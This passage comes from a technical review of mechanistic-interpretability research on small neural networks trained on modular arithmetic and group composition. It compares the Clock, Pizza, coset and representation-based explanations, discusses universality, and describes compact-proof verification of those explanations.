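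McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons which respond to a simple wave in a plus a simple wave in b are active only on approximate cosets. Together, the neurons of one frequency mark an approximate coset that contains the answer, and adding the logits of several frequencies singles out the number that gets a high logit from all of them. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out one algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph, which is the same algorithm whether a program stores its data in a linked list or a queue.

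They also ask how many frequencies this takes. In their model, the logits are the Clock's sum of cosines over m randomly chosen frequencies, each with strength 1. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.75, so six frequencies suffice. Nanda and colleagues' modulus-113 networks used three to five. For a modulus of a million, the formula gives 14, because the number grows only with the logarithm of n. The proof is heuristic, relies on several approximations, and doesn't establish how many neurons each frequency needs. Still, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically in trained networks with moduli up to 4,999. MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding are an exception. They use all ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues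 cannot explain why.

They also claim to explain the non-circular embeddings. Plotting two principal components that carry waves of different frequencies produces a looping curve instead of a circle, which they show in a network trained with modulus 91. This accounts for many odd-looking plots, but probably not for all the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside. The 99.5% threshold applies to each component separately, so an embedding made of pure waves would pass even if neighbouring components had different frequencies. The networks that failed must have had components that mixed waves or weren't wavelike.

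### The shape of the first layer

A stronger reply came in December 2025, when Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, denied that the two kinds of transformer use different operations. They looked at what the neurons of the first MLP layer receive before ReLU. By the earlier findings, a neuron with frequency f receives approximately

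cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

where φ and ψ are the phases of the two waves. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, all the neurons of that frequency receive mixtures of just two quantities, the sum of the two cosines and the sum of the two sines. These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, doubled, and over all inputs they fill a disc. If the phases vary independently, there are four quantities, and the inputs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case yields the Clock's circle, on which every pair with the same sum shares a point.

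Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the original Models A and B. In the frequency group they show for each model, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance and the points formed a disc, in the supposed Clock as well as in the Pizza. They then trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, these pairs clustered near a = b, as matching phases would imply. The statistical distance between the distributions for the two kinds of attention was 0.02 to 0.03. Each was 0.17 to 0.21 from the distribution for an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side, which learned the torus. They also counted the holes in the representations to distinguish discs (no holes) from circles (one hole). Across 100 networks of each type and depth, the first layer mostly showed discs with both kinds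 of attention, and circles appeared in later layers.

This is good evidence that Model B's attention does much less multiplying than in the Clock account, but it doesn't rule out the Clock elsewhere in the network. In a workshop abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves report that both types of transformer contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like products in later layers and logits. That is compatible with much of what Nanda and colleagues found, because their formulas described neurons after ReLU, and ReLU can create products from a plain sum.

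The retest of the 2023 measures gives less support to the claim that the networks are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed gradient symmetricity over all combinations of a, b and c instead of a sample of 100. The two types' scores overlapped, so neither measure can always identify a network's type. But the statistical distance between the types was 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference, and 0.208 for distance irrelevance. The discs can be similar even though the gradients differ, because the discs describe what neurons receive on actual questions, while the gradients describe how the network would respond to slightly altered vectors that no question produces.

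### What each description predicts

The reply undermines a sharp division into two kinds of network, but it does not show that the networks are interchangeable. The experiment with isolated circles is still the clearest reason to distinguish them. With one circle, Model A fails completely at certain differences between a and b, while Model B's accuracy doesn't depend on the difference. We can predict which pairs will fail from the Pizza formula, but not from knowing only that both models approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. It seems best to treat Clock and Pizza as ends of a scale, where a network's position depends on its attention and width.

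In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues refer to David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and from its physical realisation. They place the approximate theorem at the level of the problem, so Clock and Pizza can still be different procedures. Whether they count as the same algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm should include.

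A description this abstract could be true of almost anything. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so the theorem adds little once researchers know that neurons respond to single waves. The template is useful because it makes predictions that could have failed. It predicts a logarithmic number of frequencies, and it predicts that networks should favour exact cosets where they exist. Networks trained with modulus 66 did favour some of the frequencies that give exact cosets. A follow-up, *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026), reports a multidimensional version of the theorem in networks that in effect add lists of numbers modulo the same prime. The Pizza formula alone would not have suggested where to look for this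 version.

Researchers still use both descriptions. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits the approximate theorem with unifying all known addition algorithms, while Sager and colleagues distinguish Clock from Pizza by distance irrelevance. They trained MLPs with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31 under many learning rules, and the networks they checked scored above 0.97 on this measure. They take this to rule out the Pizza. But their networks receive a and b side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that this arrangement by itself produces high scores.

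Sager and colleagues' main result is that the circuit implementing an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same. When they equalised the size of the training signal to each neuron in the first hidden layer, the effective number of neurons in use rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256. The periodic computation stayed the same, and test accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The spread-out circuits coped better with the deletion of random neurons, but the concentrated ones adapted about twice as fast when the task changed from addition to subtraction, largely by drawing on neurons they had barely used. Two networks can therefore share both a template and a formula and still respond differently to damage or retraining.

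## Group operations, rival explanations and universality

The Clock algorithm works because numbers added modulo n behave like rotations of a circle. Many groups don't behave this way. In S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, the order of the two inputs matters, whereas two rotations of a circle give the same result in either order. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that covers both cases by replacing angles with matrices.

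### From rotations to matrices

The matrix R(θ), with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), rotates the plane by an angle θ. Multiplying R(θ) by R(φ) gives R(θ + φ). If each number a is assigned the matrix ρ(a) = R(2πka/n) for a fixed integer k, then ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(a+b), so matrix multiplication carries out addition modulo n.

A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices matches the group operation. It is irreducible if no smaller space inside it, such as a line within a plane, is mapped to itself by every matrix. Rotations of the plane usually form an irreducible representation because they turn every line. The character of an element is the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. For R(θ), the rotation by θ, the character is 2 cos θ, which is largest when θ is zero and the matrix changes nothing. In every representation,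 the identity element has the largest possible character.

S5 has seven irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard representation starts from the 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle five coordinate axes. These matrices all leave the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and removing that direction leaves four dimensions. The character of the standard representation at a permutation is the number of objects that stay in place, minus one.

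The algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues, which they call group composition via representations, has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹).

When c = ab, the element abc⁻¹ is the identity, so the right answer gets the highest score. If the representation gives every element a different matrix, no other answer ties with it. The sign representation doesn't, so on its own it leaves 60 of the 120 permutations tied for the highest score. The last step needs only a weighted sum, because the network can store ρ(c⁻¹) in its output weights.

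For addition modulo n, the entries of ρ(a) are the cosines and sines that Nanda and colleagues found in the embedding, and the score is 2 cos(2πk(a+b−c)/n). This computation is the Clock algorithm, and each key frequency k corresponds to one irreducible representation.

### The evidence from S5

Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and separate embeddings for the left and right permutations. Its logits correlated with the characters of the sign and standard representations (0.51 and 0.77) and with no others. Together, these two characters explained 84.8% of the logits' variance. Replacing the logits with this two-part approximation cut the loss by 70%.

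The weights showed the same pattern. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, one for the sign representation and 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 standard matrices. Of the 128 neurons, 7 used the sign representation, 119 used the standard one, and 2 never became active. The researchers could also recover the product matrices ρ(ab) from the activations almost exactly. When they removed the standard product from the activations, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, above the 4.8 of uniform guessing. Removing the parts that depended on a or b alone made no difference.

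The evidence is weakest for the multiplication step. The product matrix ρ(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variance of the standard neurons, compared with 77% for the separate matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b). Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons multiply in one dimension, but not how they multiply 4 × 4 matrices. Their evidence shows that information about ρ(ab) is present and necessary, but it is compatible with more than one way of computing ρ(ab).

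### Strong and weak universality

The universality hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim only that these networks share common principles, which each network implements in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

Chughtai and colleagues tested both claims on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, all permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five. They trained an MLP and a transformer on each group, repeating each training run with four different random seeds. In every case, a few irreducible representations explained between 93% and 100% of the variance of the embedding and output weights. They took this as evidence for weak universality.

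The description fit some cases better than others. Keeping only the predicted part of the computation lowered the loss for permutations, but for transformers adding modulo 118 it raised the average loss from 0.00000017 to 0.255. This increase suggests that the description left something out, though one bad run among four could have caused much of it.

Networks differed in which representations they learned, contrary to strong universality. Across 50 seeds on S5, they most often learned the sign and standard representations, but some learned others or more than two, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently used fewer representations than MLPs despite having more weights. Some networks learned five-dimensional representations when four dimensions would have sufficed, although Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer low dimensions. Networks usually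 learned the sign representation first, but they did not learn the others in strict order of dimension.

Later theory supports this division between a common principle and a random choice. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied an idealised network that squares its neurons' inputs and is trained on every pair of group elements. They proved that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate with probability one. The random starting weights determine which representation each neuron learns.

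The order in which networks learn representations may be less arbitrary than it looked. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved that two-layer networks learn one representation at a time, in an order set by how strongly each appears in the encoding of the inputs. Their proof assumes vanishingly small starting weights, so chance may still affect the order in ordinary training.

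### Neurons that respond to cosets

Stander and colleagues retrained the same kind of network on S5 and S6 and concluded that it doesn't multiply matrices. Each neuron's input to the ReLU is the sum of one number from the left permutation and one from the right. In nearly every neuron, they found that each of these numbers took only a few distinct values and was constant on the cosets of some subgroup. S5 has only 156 subgroups, so they could test each neuron against all of them.

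One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether the object in place 5 ends up in place 1. The right permutation acts first and moves this object to some place i. The left permutation then moves whatever is in some place j to place 1. The neuron receives 2i − 6 from the right permutation and 6 − 2j from the left, which add up to 2(i − j). The total is zero exactly when i = j, which is when the object moves from place 5 to place 1. The right permutations that share a value of i form a coset, as do the left permutations that share a value of j.

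ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so this neuron also outputs zero when i is smaller than j. A partner neuron with the opposite signs is active in those cases. If either neuron is active, the object from place 5 is not in place 1, and the output weights favour permutations that don't put it there. There are 25 combinations of starting and final place, which are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

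Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5. Removing the few neurons that didn't concentrate on cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them, and the other two still reached 98% and 99%. The researchers then tested their account by altering the networks. Reversing the sign of the input from one permutation reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%, because opposite numbers still cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which responds to negative and positive totals alike, cut the average loss from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

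They gave several reasons for denying that the network multiplies matrices:

- They found no stored representation matrices and no matrix products, except for the sign, where the "matrices" are just 1 and −1.
- The logits can match characters without any matrix multiplication. For the standard representation, the character of abc⁻¹ is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the same pattern.
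- Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm doesn't predict that neurons concentrate on cosets, or that absolute values improve the result.
- Neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81%. For neurons whose subgroups were merely of the same type, often with the same representation, the correlation was about zero.

The second point greatly weakens the logit evidence, since both algorithms predict it. But the coset account doesn't explain why a neuron would use a single irreducible representation, because functions that are constant on cosets usually mix several.

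### A set of vectors that explains both

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that connects the two accounts. The matrices of a representation can permute a finite set of vectors. For S4, the group of permutations of four objects, one such set is the four corners of a tetrahedron, which each matrix rearranges. For the standard representation of S5, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

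Each neuron in their account uses two vectors from the set, b and b′, and a direction a that is the same for all neurons of the circuit. If x and y are the two inputs, the neuron computes

ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

The term bᵀρ(x)a is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It also depends only on which corner the inverse of ρ(x) moves b to, so it takes at most five values and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues prove that a function that is both a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x) and constant on cosets must have this form.

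The input to ReLU is zero when the product xy moves b′ to b. The output weight for each possible answer z is −bᵀρ(z)b′, so an active neuron most strongly lowers the scores of answers that would move b′ to b. A complete circuit repeats this test for every pair of vectors. This is similar to the 25 questions about objects and places, but with the output weights specified. The network does not need to form the matrix ρ(x)ρ(y) as a separate step, which supports Stander and colleagues' account of the mechanism, although Chughtai and colleagues correctly identified the features it is built from.

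A theorem by He and colleagues also gives partial support. In their idealised network, the rank of each neuron's coefficient matrix falls to one, so two vectors determine the matrix, as in bᵀρ(x)a. The theorem doesn't prove that the vectors form a finite set.

The new account also explains why networks in the earlier results learned the standard four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than a second one, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the second performs better for the same overall size of weights. The smallest set of vectors that the standard representation permutes has five members, so a complete circuit needs at least 5² = 25 neurons. In the second representation, odd permutations also flip each vector to its opposite, so the smallest set has ten vectors and the circuit needs at least 10² = 100 neurons.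 Wu and colleagues report that the size of the smallest set predicts how often networks learn each representation of S5, while dimension does not.

This may not hold under all training conditions. In He and colleagues' experiments on S4, networks learned higher-dimensional representations more often, because random starting weights give them a head start. Those networks were very wide, so the number of neurons a circuit needs may have mattered less.

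### Explanations as proofs

Wu and colleagues tested their account with compact proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers convert an explanation into a formal guarantee of the network's performance, then judge the explanation by how tight the guarantee is and how little computation it takes. The simplest way to get a guarantee is to run the network on all 14,400 ordered pairs of elements in S5, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A correct explanation should make it possible to prove a guarantee with less computation.

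Their program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. In that network, the right answer leads by the same margin on every question, so checking one question is enough. For each question, the program then calculates an upper limit on how far the real logits could differ from the idealised ones. If this limit is smaller than the margin, the real network must answer correctly. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because its idealised network would be too different from the real one to prove anything.

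Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on S5:

| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every question | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and zero for most of the others. Many of the failures occurred because either the direction a varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. The average for the 55% of networks without these problems was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues identified the problems by investigating networks with poor guarantees, so 50.4% is the fairer measure of how much they understood. Networks in which a varied also tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution.

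These failures limit the case for weak universality. The networks shared basic features, since all had neurons that used single representations and concentrated on cosets. But the full account of how the neurons work together fitted only about half of them, even though all the networks had the same design and task.

The zero for cosets is weak evidence against that account, which could be true but too vague to support a proof. Stander and colleagues did not specify the exact output weights or how large a neuron's input should be when it isn't zero, and they did not mention the bias, a constant that the network adds to each logit. Wu and colleagues had to make worst-case assumptions about whatever the explanation left open, and they concede that some of these may have been unnecessarily pessimistic.

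Wu and colleagues also argue that the interventions of Stander and colleagues are weak evidence for cosets. They repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful subgroups, so the coset algorithm cannot work. Yet every intervention changed performance in the same direction as in S5. Reversing one sign reduced accuracy to zero, reversing both did no harm, and using absolute values lowered the loss. A different result in S5 would have been strong evidence against the coset account, but other algorithms would also produce the result that Stander and colleagues found. One could reply that networks for modular addition have approximate cosets, as McCracken and colleagues argue, and that the interventions detect something the two kinds of network share. Even then, the interventions would not be evidence for exact cosets in particular.

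Compact proofs are hard to extend to larger models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the main bottleneck as writing the proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand. It explores deriving proofs from a crosscoder, a separately trained tool that breaks a model's activations into features shared across layers.

### Multiplication

Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime amounts to adding their discrete logarithms, the exponents when they are written as powers of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 · 6 = 3²⁺³ = 3⁵ = 5.

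Two teams reported in 2024 that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, whereas a few suffice for addition. In June 2026, *The Discrete-Log Clock* traced this finding to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. A wave that is regular in the discrete logarithm looks irregular when the numbers are in their usual order. The study trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 with the same design and settings Nanda and colleagues used for addition. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding had no key frequencies and none of the 512 neurons worked mainly at a single frequency. When the numbers were sorted by discrete logarithm, the same weights showed four key frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56), and 496 neurons worked mainly at a single frequency.

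Follow-up experiments found similarly sparse patterns for ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of random seeds for modulus 113. This is good evidence that most of the networks treat multiplication as addition of exponents. It is weaker evidence that they use the Clock, since a Pizza network would also use a few frequencies, and the study reports no ablations that could distinguish the two.

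Multiplication modulo a composite number is not a group operation, because some nonzero numbers have no inverse. Modulo 15, for example, 4 · 3 and 14 · 3 both equal 12, so multiplying by 3 cannot be undone. The scoring rule of Chughtai and colleagues needs an inverse for every possible answer. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, July 2026) studies how a transformer handles multiplication without these inverses, mainly for modulus 165 = 3 · 5 · 11.

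Chen and colleagues sorted the numbers into classes by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 6, this gives {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. Each of these classes is a small group under multiplication, with its own identity. In {2, 4}, the identity is 4, because 4 · 2 = 2 and 4 · 4 = 4. Since 2 · 2 = 4, 2 is its own inverse. They proposed that the network first works out which class the product belongs to, then scores the answers in that class using its inverses.

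Several measurements fit this proposal. The numbers modulo 165 fall into eight classes, and in the five largest, a few frequencies explained at least 94% of the variance of the embeddings. One attention head had a block pattern that followed the classes, while the other three varied more finely within them. The predicted characters explained from 71.2% of the variance of the logits for the largest class, which has 80 numbers, to 99.4% for a class of two.

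Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational, and they did not reconstruct how the neurons combine the two inputs. Their account also requires a modulus with no repeated prime factor. Modulo 4, for example, the number 2 forms a class by itself, but 2 · 2 = 0 falls outside it, so the class has no identity or local inverse for a network to use.
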